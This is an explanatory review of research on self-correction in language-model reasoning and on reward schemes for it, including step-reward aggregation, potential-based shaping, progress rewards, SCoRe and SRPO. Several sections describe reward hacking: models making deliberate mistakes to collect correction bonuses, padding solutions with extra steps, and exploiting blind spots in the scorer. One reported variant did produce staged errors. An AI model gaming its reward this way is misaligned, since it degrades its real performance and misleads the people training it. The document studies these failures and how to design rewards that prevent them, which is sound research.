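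Unrealistic planted errors can't explain this, because the program that planted the multiplication errors exactly reproduced at least 95% of the natural ones when given 10,000 tries per case. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise on mistakes in the contexts where it tends to make them. They suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, has been better at producing self-correction. Their result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning did not teach correction to a model trained only on error-free solutions. Full fine-tuning did, but it took about as much data as the original training.

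*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a way for models to practise on natural mistakes. The model starts partway through a failed solution and has to recover. Because the trainer supplies the mistake, training can reward only the recovery.

Kang and colleagues, who found that reflections seldom change an answer, also asked why training on reflective solutions helps. They took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six datasets by cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered 3,405 questions and the one with the least covered 6,754. Averaged over two models, training on the most reflective data gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the least reflective. Of that gain,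 3.75 points came from getting the first candidate answer right more often and 0.3 points came from changing the answer afterwards.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that included a correction from a wrong answer to a right one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.9% when no example included such a correction and 26.6% when every example did. Its chance of following a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5% and 6%. For these models, reflective solutions were useful training data, but those that corrected a wrong answer were no more useful than those that only confirmed a right one. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections help by showing the model several ways to solve a problem.

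However, they counted only what came after the first candidate answer as reflection. If a model makes a mistake in S1 and corrects it in the next sentence, the correction counts towards a right first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from corrections too.

The best number of mistakes in training data also depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built solutions with a set number of backtracks and trained models on them. In each backtrack, the solution entered a wrong branch, returned to the last sound decision and continued correctly. The models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and correct formatting. The accuracies below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three kinds of puzzle. In ARC-1D, the model must find a rule that transforms a pattern, and in Countdown,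 it must combine four to six numbers to reach a target.

| Backtracks per training solution | ARC-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (Sudoku: five) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (Sudoku: ten) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

Backtracks helped most in Countdown and Sudoku, where a solver often has to try a branch to find out whether it works. Too many did harm even there. In Countdown, three backtracks were worse than none. The best number is uncertain because training was sometimes unstable. For example, a smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five backtracks but 0% with one or ten.

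### When does correcting beat starting again?

A model that has made a mistake can try to correct it or discard the attempt and start again. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyse this choice mathematically in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. They use "in-context search" to mean making, criticising and revising attempts within one chain of thought, while the failed attempts remain in the context.

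Independent attempts are a poor way to solve long problems. If each step of a 20-step solution has a 50% chance of being right, an attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. Wolf and colleagues show that in-context search can do far better under four assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model has at least some small chance of writing a correct next step.
- After a failed attempt, reflection has a reasonable chance of identifying the earliest wrong step, at least once the same mistake has led to several failures.
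- The model becomes less likely to write a step each time reflection flags it.
- The model does not resume from a partial solution that it has already flagged as wrong.

The rule for the third assumption is

new score of a step = original score − η × number of times reflection has flagged it

where the score is the logarithm of the step's relative likelihood, up to a constant, and η sets how strongly the model responds. Each flag divides the relative likelihood by the same factor. In a related model of noisy reflection, Wolf and colleagues derive the best value of η. If 80% of flags correctly mark the first wrong step and the other 20% mark the last right one, each flag should divide the step's relative likelihood by four.

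Under these assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step. With independent attempts, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Reflection can reduce the number of attempts because each failure rules out more solutions. Identifying S3 as the mistake rules out every solution that builds on the total of 70, whereas learning only that a finished solution was wrong rules out just that solution.

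Wolf and colleagues also prove that reflection can be useless. Suppose it flags no steps in the first half of a solution until it has eliminated every wrong step in the second half, and every wrong beginning can continue in at least two ways. For a 40-step solution, the chance of a right first step then stays the same through about a million failed attempts, because the model keeps trying new endings for a bad beginning. In the divisibility problem, this would be like rejecting "The answer is 70" but keeping S3. If reflection finds each mistake only after a delay, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the delay.

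Reflection can also lower the chance of a right solution if it marks a wrong step as right and so makes that step more likely. Wolf and colleagues conclude that ruling out bad steps is safer than reinforcing steps that seem good, because a model can't verify that a step is right without solving the problem.

Wolf and colleagues' tests on real models support parts of this account. A 4-billion-parameter model could often find the earliest wrong step in simple arithmetic and equations with one planted error. On problems from the 2025 AIME, they measured how often a small reasoning model succeeded when it continued from successive points in its own solutions. Most self-corrections changed this success rate only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. The assumption that models don't resume from flagged beginnings often failed, because models got stuck in loops and returned to ideas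 they had already rejected. The researchers attribute many of the unsuccessful solutions to these loops.

The theory supports the value of being able to correct mistakes, but a wrong step is useful only for what the model learns by ruling it out. The theory compares in-context search with repeated independent attempts, and in both cases a right first attempt would end the search at once. The main theorem is also only about the number of attempts until a right solution appears, and doesn't cover whether the model would recognise that solution and stop.

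### Mistakes at answer time

Real models do not always stop at a right solution. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a chain of thought with later ones, using five open models on the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. They excluded cases in which both were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time, and a right answer to a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time. The exclusion raises both percentages but does not affect which change is more common.

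Kang and colleagues found a small benefit instead. Across eight models and five mathematics benchmarks, the text after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. The two studies used mostly different models and divided up the solutions differently, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, further work after a first answer corrected few wrong answers.

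The small average gain can still matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at what a detector flagged as its first candidate answer, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. On the harder 2025 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of these losses may come from the detector stopping the model too early.

A more direct test is to remove a mistake from a chain of thought and see what happens. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, after analysing solutions from ten reasoning models. They first had a language model map each solution and mark the branches that the reasoner had tried and abandoned. In every model, among solutions to the same question, those with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right. This share predicted right answers better than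 the solution's length or the amount of checking in it.

Feng and colleagues then took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer and cut them off at an abandoned branch. They had the model continue from three versions of the text, with the branch kept, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
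|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues infer that a failed attempt continues to influence the model after the model abandons it. Summarizing the branch always helped less than removing it completely, and for the first branch in GPT-oss-120B, most of the gain disappeared. If the model had learned something useful from the failed branch, the summary should have helped more than removal. This is evidence against the idea that models benefit from having made the mistake.

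The experiment used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so it was more likely to find harmful branches. In successful solutions, an abandoned branch may have led the model to a better method. An abandoned branch may also contain no mistake. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes a single local repair, which it treats as healthy, from repeated backtracking that clusters late in a solution.

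Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, help separate the harm of mistakes from the benefit of correcting them. They had a language model label reasoning failures in 15,282 solutions from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which could also read images. When the labels showed no failure, models reached the right answer 96% to 99% of the time. When the labels showed at least one, reasoning models reached it 40.8% of the time on MATH problems and ordinary models 17.8%. Reasoning models thus recovered much more often than ordinary models, but they still reached the right answer far more often when their solutions had no failures.

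Among solutions with a failure, those that contained self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. Across all solutions, the advantage was only 12 points for text-only models, because a correction is also a sign that something has gone wrong. Harder questions could produce both more corrections and more wrong answers, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight solutions to each of 250 questions. A small reasoning model was right 27 points more often when it corrected itself, and an ordinary model 8 points more often. These are still correlations, and a solution may contain a correction because the model was already able to solve the problem.

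### Harder problems and newer models

On hard mathematical proofs, revision brings clearer benefits. *OProver* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in a formal language and revises them using error messages from the program that checks them. The paper compares many fresh attempts with fewer, repeatedly revised ones at the same total budget, which is close to the comparison in Wolf and colleagues' theory. On most benchmarks, results kept improving up to 16 rounds per attempt. On PutnamBench, a set of very hard university competition problems, about eight rounds worked best, because using the budget on a few long attempts is risky when each is unlikely to succeed. The checker also gives the model reliable information about its errors, which the model often lacks when reviewing its own prose.

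Models can also improve their work without such a checker. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes a system that finds a problem's answer before trying to prove it. The system solved 265 of 340 PutnamBench problems without checking its own work, 292 with up to ten rounds of self-checking, and 293 with up to thirty. On an easier set, it solved all 194 problems without self-checking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that proofs of problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist improved as the model reviewed and rewrote them up to seven times.

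Some of the most capable systems include revision in their design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research system with separate components for writing, checking and revising proofs, which has moved from olympiad problems to research-level mathematics. But the paper also notes that Nomos, another system, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition without feedback-based revision, by generating solutions in parallel, then scoring and consolidating them.

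Stronger models also need fewer corrections on the same problems. *Magenta* (2026) reports results for two models in a system that combines mathematical reasoning with formal checking. On problems from a 2026 Harvard–MIT competition, a 7-billion-parameter model needed about three rounds on average and as many as ten, while a 375-billion-parameter model needed about one and never more than two. Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar trend on visual mathematics problems. For a 2-billion-parameter model, solutions with self-correction were 30 points more accurate than those without it, but for a 32-billion-parameter model the difference was only 6 points. Self-correction therefore seems most useful on problems near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves as models improve.

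Timing appears to matter as well. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly sampled the provisional answers of two models as they reasoned. When a wrong answer had appeared in all the recent samples, a short continuation reached the right one 10% of the time for Qwen3 and 5% for a DeepSeek model. When fewer than half of the recent samples agreed with the current answer, the rates were 31% and 28%. This pattern is consistent with mistakes becoming harder to correct the longer a model relies on them, though persistent wrong answers may simply come from harder problems.

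Newer models often work as agents, carrying out computer tasks over many steps, and these agents recover from many mistakes without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web.

*SecondChance* (2026) applies a stricter standard by distinguishing correcting an error from recovering completely. On a test of tool use, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of errors when given a repair plan but completely recovered from only 19%. Gemma-4-31B corrected 30% and completely recovered from 24%. In the divisibility problem, S4 repairs everything that S3 got wrong, but an agent that has booked the wrong flight must also cancel that booking. Rewarding the correcting step alone could therefore reward an incomplete repair.

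## When does a reward scheme make a deliberate mistake pay?

A mistake can earn reward without improving accuracy, depending on how the scheme adds up its rewards. The divisibility problem is small enough to work this out by hand. The corrected solution states the false total of 70 in S3 and fixes it in S4. If that solution earns more than the clean one, training will tend to make the mistake more common, even on problems the model could have solved cleanly.

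### Adding up step scores

The table compares four solutions, assuming a scorer that makes no errors and marks a correction as right. The padded solution is the clean one followed by an empty reflection, which the scorer accepts because nothing in it is false. The uncorrected solution goes from S3 to "The answer is 70."

| Reward for the solution | Clean | Padded | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
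| Sum, with 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum, with 1 for a right step and −1 for a wrong one | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean, with 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score, with 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the mistake doesn't lower the score, because S3 earns nothing and S4 earns the point that the clean calculation would have earned. Padding raises the score, because each further acceptable step adds 1. Deducting 1 for a wrong step penalizes the mistake, but one more right step cancels the deduction. A model could get back to 4 by splitting S4 in two, first pointing out the double count and then subtracting 10. It could also split the steps of a clean solution, but a mistake gives it plausible content for extra steps.

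Using the mean removes the reward for padding a flawless solution, but padding still dilutes a mistake. If S3 is the only wrong step among ten, the mean is 0.9. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that was 40% the share of right steps and 60% the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps, and its accuracy was the lowest among the four PRM-based schemes they compared. When another scheme divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step.

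In their most accurate scheme, when the PRM rates a solution as correct overall, only the steps it rates as correct receive the positive advantage, and the wrong steps receive zero. S3 would get 0 instead of the +0.58 it gets under ordinary GRPO, while S4 would keep its +0.58. Average accuracy on three test sets was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every step received the same advantage. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this scheme also led the model to pad its solutions with extra steps.

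*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure with summed step rewards. Its PRM scored "thinking" steps highly, and the model learned to write more of them without advancing the solution. The paper proposes using the lowest step score as the total instead, so that padding can't raise it. But once S3 has set the total to 0, the step scores can't reward the model for writing S4, and only a separate reward for the final answer can.

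### Potential-based shaping

Adding intermediate rewards to the reward for the final result is called reward shaping. Its best-known failure comes from a 1998 experiment, described in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which a learning program had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. A model that is rewarded for correcting mistakes but not penalised for making them can similarly gain reward by making mistakes on purpose and then correcting them.

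Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general remedy in 1999. Their method assigns a number, called the potential and written Φ, to every state the learner can be in. For a language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far. The extra reward for a step that leads from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a solution with N steps, the changes add up to

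[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + ... + [Φ(sN) − Φ(sN−1)] = Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the version with discounting:

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

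The starting potential is the same for every solution to a problem, so it cannot change which solution is best. The final potential can change the ranking because different solutions end in different states. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, and leaving out the shared starting potential, shaping makes these worth 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worse one. Setting the potential of every end state to zero prevents this.

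For a corrected mistake, a natural potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Consider a model that finds the divisibility problem harder than the one assumed earlier and often fails to notice the double count:

| | Start | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Change | | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

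The changes sum to 0.5. In the clean solution, the third step raises the chance from 0.7 to 0.9, so the changes are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which also sum to 0.5. S4's reward is three times that of the clean calculation, but most of it only offsets the loss at S3. The final potential is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This violates Grześ's condition but does no harm, because it only counts the reward for the answer a second time. If the final potential were zero, the step rewards of every solution would sum to −0.5, whether the answer was right or wrong.

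If the scheme instead rewards each step with the chance of success itself, the corrected solution earns 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.5 and the clean one earns 3.2. So although soft rollout labels ranked finished solutions sensibly, they would favour the mistake if a trainer added them up as rewards.

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem that a potential-based reward always preserves the best behaviour and that no other form guarantees this. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the rewards around any loop must sum to zero, or the learner can collect extra reward by going round it. A bonus for corrections with no matching penalty for mistakes breaks this rule. It may still be harmless in a particular task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

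Some researchers use extra rewards that are not potential-based and reduce them over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this during training so that the extra rewards do not change which behaviour is best at the end. The paper also notes that an earlier method for converting any reward into a potential-based one can still change which behaviour is best.

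Applying the theorem to language models also requires care. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the step rewards for a chain of thought sum to a bonus for the finished response, so the trainer computes only that bonus. This saves computation but loses any information about which step helped. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using model for the change in its provisional answer's correctness after it uses a tool. The paper treats the theorem only as a "soundness argument", because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and the provisional answer only roughly indicates how promising the state is.

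### The break-even condition

Designers might reward only the gains and ignore the drops, to avoid discouraging risky but useful steps. In the example, the corrected solution would then receive 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the clean one. The 0.4 difference is the drop that the scheme ignores.

A model that stages an error also takes a risk, because the repair might fail. If p is the chance that it succeeds, staging pays when

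p × (reward for wrong then right) + (1 − p) × (reward for wrong and never fixed) > reward for right first

A mistake counts as staged only if the model could have been right first. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a correction adds a bonus b. If the model corrects its mistakes with probability p, a staged mistake earns p(1 + b) on average. This is more than the model would earn by being right first when p(1 + b) > 1, or b > 1/p − 1. The bonus has to exceed 1.5 if the model can fix only 40% of its mistakes, but only about 0.01 if it can fix 99%.

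Those are the rates at which Wu and colleagues' error-trained model fixed natural and planted errors in multiplication. Planted errors are easier to fix because a natural mistake usually reflects something the model has overlooked or does not know, which also makes it hard to repair. When a model stages an error, it can already produce the right step, and training will favour whichever mistakes it repairs most reliably. A bonus of 0.1 would therefore be far too small for a natural mistake to raise the expected reward, but ten times what a staged mistake needs.

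A common safeguard is to give bonuses only when the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends this after a run in which the model collected separate rewards for good reasoning behaviour while its accuracy fell. The safeguard does little against staged errors, since a successfully staged error ends in a right answer. Limiting the bonus to one per solution also helps only partly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of action earns the most, so a model could still gain by staging one error per solution.

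The break-even condition suggests that correcting a wrong answer should never earn more than answering correctly the first time. A model then gains nothing by making a deliberate mistake, however reliably it can correct it. The final reward in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* satisfies this rule. The model answers a question, writes a case against its own answer, judges that case and answers again. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1, and a sound judgement earns 0.4, for a total of 2.4. The reward for the final answer doubles only when both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, so a model that then corrects itself also earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the opposing answer was right, correcting itself earns the model 1.4. First-answer accuracy did not fall in the reported runs, but the paper treats this only as a check, because accuracy rose in every version of the training.

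### Discounting, length costs and scoring errors

Discounting gives S3's loss slightly more weight relative to S4's gain, because the loss comes first. If the scheme rewards plain changes in the chance of success and the trainer discounts by 5% per step, the corrected solution gets 0.43 and the clean one 0.46. If the scheme rewards only gains, the corrected solution still scores higher, with 0.79 against 0.46. When the shaping formula includes the discount and the final potential is zero, the step rewards don't affect the comparison, but discounting the reward for the final answer still slightly favours the shorter solution.

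A penalty per step also breaks ties in favour of the clean solution, so even a tiny penalty is enough when the scheme rewards gains and deducts for losses. If the scheme only rewards gains, the penalty has to exceed 0.4 per step to remove S3's advantage. The clean solution's four steps would then lose it more than 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 it earns from its step rewards and right answer combined. The penalty also applies to useful checks, such as confirming the answer by a second method.

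Errors by the scorer matter more. Let m be the chance that the scorer accepts S3 as right. Under the scheme that gives 1 for a right step and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward for S3 is

m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

If the scorer misses the mistake more than half the time, the corrected solution earns more than the clean one, even with no bonus for the correction. Scorers detect some kinds of mistake much better than others, so even one with a good average can have blind spots where it misses more than half the mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. The best PRM that Rahman and colleagues trained scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. During reinforcement learning, their PRM also marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions, which it had trouble with, so padding a solution can make its mistakes harder to catch.

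Potential-based rewards tolerate some of these errors. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training, as long as it is zero at the end. If the scorer puts the chance of success after S3 at 0.8 instead of 0.3, S3 gains 0.1 and S4 gains only 0.1, but the total is still 0.5. Giving individual steps the wrong credit can slow learning, but the mistake earns no more reward overall. An error in the final potential does change the total, so if the scheme doesn't set that potential to zero, a persuasive solution ending at 70 could keep an undeserved reward.

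### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed application of these ideas to step-by-step reasoning. It argues that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of reaching the right answer, rather than whether the step is mathematically correct. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. If writing down the total of 70 made the double count easier to notice, S3 could earn a positive reward even though it is false.

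The chance of success depends on who continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure it with a separate model, which they call the prover, because using the model in training would produce the same updates as rewarding final answers alone. The reward for a step is

Q + α × (the prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step)

where Q is the chance that the model in training succeeds after the step, and α sets the weight of the progress reward.

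This formula credits each step only with its own change in the prover's chances, so S4's gain does not flow back to S3. With the chances in the table above, the progress term is −0.4 for S3 and +0.2 for the clean calculation, so training favours the clean calculation at that point. S4 still receives +0.6 once the mistake is there. The formula also helps against staging. If a model always repaired S3, its Q would be almost the same after S3 as after the clean step, so a reward for the final answer alone would hardly discourage the mistake. A prover that doesn't always repair S3 would still lower the reward for it.

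The benefit disappears if the prover is too strong. Setlur and colleagues built some provers by letting a model try K times and keep its best attempt, which raises a chance of success q to

1 − (1 − q)^K

If the prover gets four attempts, its chance of success drops at S3 from 0.99 to 0.76, rather than from 0.7 to 0.3. With 32 attempts, it succeeds almost every time from either point, so S3 receives practically no penalty. A prover that almost never succeeds reveals just as little about the step. In a search experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

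In reinforcement learning on MATH problems, progress rewards raised the accuracy of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by over 7% compared with an outcome reward model, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. When the reward was instead a strong prover's chance of success at each step, without subtracting the chance before it, the models learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could succeed from any rephrasing, so each one earned a high reward. These results show that rewarding the change in a prover's chance of success can work much better than rewarding the chance itself, but they do not show whether the models made more or fewer mistakes that they later corrected.

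### Scoring only the active derivation

Progress rewards depend on how likely a model is to recover from S3. An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes scoring only the active derivation, which is what remains of the argument after removing everything the model has retracted. This would judge the soundness of the reasoning and still give credit for a correction.

The proposal represents the argument as a graph whose nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and answers, with arrows showing which conclusions follow from which. An ordinary step adds to the graph, while a correction can also delete from it. After each step, a program would write out the current graph as a plain solution without backtracking, and a PRM would estimate the probability that this solution contains an error. A step that lowers this probability improves the argument, and one that raises it introduces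 or worsens a mistake.

In the divisibility problem, the estimated probability of error might be 0.05 after S2 and 0.95 after S3. S4 deletes the total of 70 and replaces it with 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, so the estimate falls back to 0.05. If the reward for each step is the fall in this probability, S3 earns −0.9 and S4 earns +0.9. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the negative of the error probability as the potential. After S4, the corrected solution has the same active derivation as the clean one, so both earn the same total and making the error deliberately gains nothing. An empty reflection adds nothing to the graph and earns about zero. This scheme improves on the lowest-score rule because S3 no longer lowers the whole solution's score after S4 has removed it. As with progress rewards, the scheme must penalize S3. If it rewarded only improvements, making the error and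 then correcting it would earn a net reward of 0.9.

The hard part is deciding what the model has retracted. In S4 the model openly rejects the 70, but it might instead count again by another method and never mention the 70. Under the definition in the appendix, a graph is erroneous if any node in it is false, so an abandoned 70 would still count against the solution. That would favour open retraction over silently moving on. But a model might also write "ignore the above" after any doubtful step, and so avoid the penalty without finding out what was wrong.

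The proposal is untested. The paper says that its PRM, trained on solutions without backtracking, "could in principle" score successive active derivations. But the paper reports no experiment on building the graphs, scoring them or using the scores in training.

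## What happened when models were paid extra for correcting themselves?

Several research teams have given models extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. In one well-documented case, the model began to give wrong first answers that it could then correct. In these schemes, the model makes two complete attempts at a problem and both answers are checked, so the corrected mistake is a whole attempt rather than a single step such as S3. In the divisibility problem, the first attempt would end at 70 and the second at 60.

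*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, an early scheme of this kind from Google DeepMind. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou et al., 2025) uses a smaller bonus to train models that read images as well as text. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu et al., 2026) tests a variant of the SRPO reward before proposing its own method, Octopus. The table gives each scheme's total reward for the two attempts, excluding rewards for format and length.

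| Scheme | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 2 | 11 | 0 | −9 |
| SRPO | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variant tested before Octopus | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

SCoRe's published results show no sign of staged errors, even though, judging by the totals, it should have produced the most. The variant with a difference of only 0.25 produced them after about 200 training steps. Credit assignment explains this, because SCoRe does not use the total to train the first attempt.

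### A large bonus that did not reach the first attempt

Kumar and colleagues wanted to fix a model whose answers got worse when it checked its work. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 MATH problems and then told it, whether or not its solution was right, "There might be an error in the solution above." Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and corrected wrong answers on 4.6%.

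Simpler training did not solve this. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections produced at best a 1.8-point gain between attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the second attempt improved both attempts equally, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct mistakes or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

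SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, with a strong penalty if the model's first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

reward for the second attempt = r2 + α(r2 − r1)

Here r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10. The reward is 1 + 10 = 11 for correcting a wrong answer and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. If both answers are right or both are wrong, there is no bonus.

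Training credited each attempt only with its own reward. A right first attempt earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, whatever came next, so the model gained nothing by making a mistake just to correct it. The first attempt's reward was already fixed when the model wrote its second. With the bonus, a right second attempt then earned 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10).

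This would change if the second attempt's reward also counted towards the first. With a discount factor γ, the first attempt would be credited with

r1 + γ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)]

Two right answers would then earn 1 + γ, and a corrected mistake would earn γ(1 + α). If the model can always repair the mistake, staging pays when

γ(1 + α) > 1 + γ, which simplifies to γα > 1

With α = 10, any discount factor above 0.1 gives a wrong first attempt that is later corrected more credit than a right one that stays right. With no discounting, the first attempt would be credited with the full total, which is 11 in the first case and 2 in the second. By the break-even condition derived earlier, staging would then earn more reward on average even for a model that repaired only a fifth of its mistakes.

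In one test, Kumar and colleagues let later reward count toward earlier answers, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. The model again stopped correcting itself. But γα was only 0.8, so two right answers earned 1.8 and a corrected mistake earned 1.6. The test therefore shows little about whether a model would stage errors when doing so earns more reward. Keeping α at 10 would have been more informative.

Another way to remove the incentive is to complete the bonus. SCoRe rewards the change in correctness between the attempts, much like potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the change from no answer to the first answer. Adding α × r1 to the first attempt's reward would supply the missing part. Without discounting, two right answers would then earn 12 and a corrected mistake 11, so being right the first time would earn more reward even if the first attempt were credited with all the later reward.

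The MATH results show what the bonus and the other parts of SCoRe contributed:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Adding the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, a small gain of nine problems out of 500. First-attempt accuracy was unchanged, whereas staging mistakes would be expected to lower it. Most of SCoRe's benefit in the second attempt came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

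Corrections contributed more in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 56.7% for the original model, and the share of problems the model got wrong and then corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. First-attempt accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 53.7% for the original, a difference of about two problems, which is too small to suggest that the model was staging mistakes. But the drop does show a weakness in the paper's measure of self-correction, the gain in accuracy between attempts. A model can increase that gain by getting worse at its first attempt, so the measure is reliable only alongside first-attempt accuracy.

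### A small bonus that produced staged errors

In SRPO, a model writes a solution, a reflection on it and a second solution. The model receives a reward of 0.5 if the first solution is right. A second reward depends on the effect of the reflection: 0.25 for keeping a right answer, 0.5 for correcting a wrong one, 0 for failing to correct a wrong one, and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

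SRPO uses GRPO, so the total reward for a response also determines the credit for its first solution, unlike in SCoRe. A right answer that the model keeps earns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a corrected mistake earns 0.5. A bonus for responses close to a target length adds at most 0.1, which is too small to make up the difference. A model therefore loses reward by making a mistake on purpose, even if it always corrects it.

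The bonus seems to have helped modestly. Wan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 53.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% after ordinary GRPO. Removing the reward for the reflection's effect lowered the average to 52.0%. These scores measure only final answers, so they do not show how the first solutions changed.

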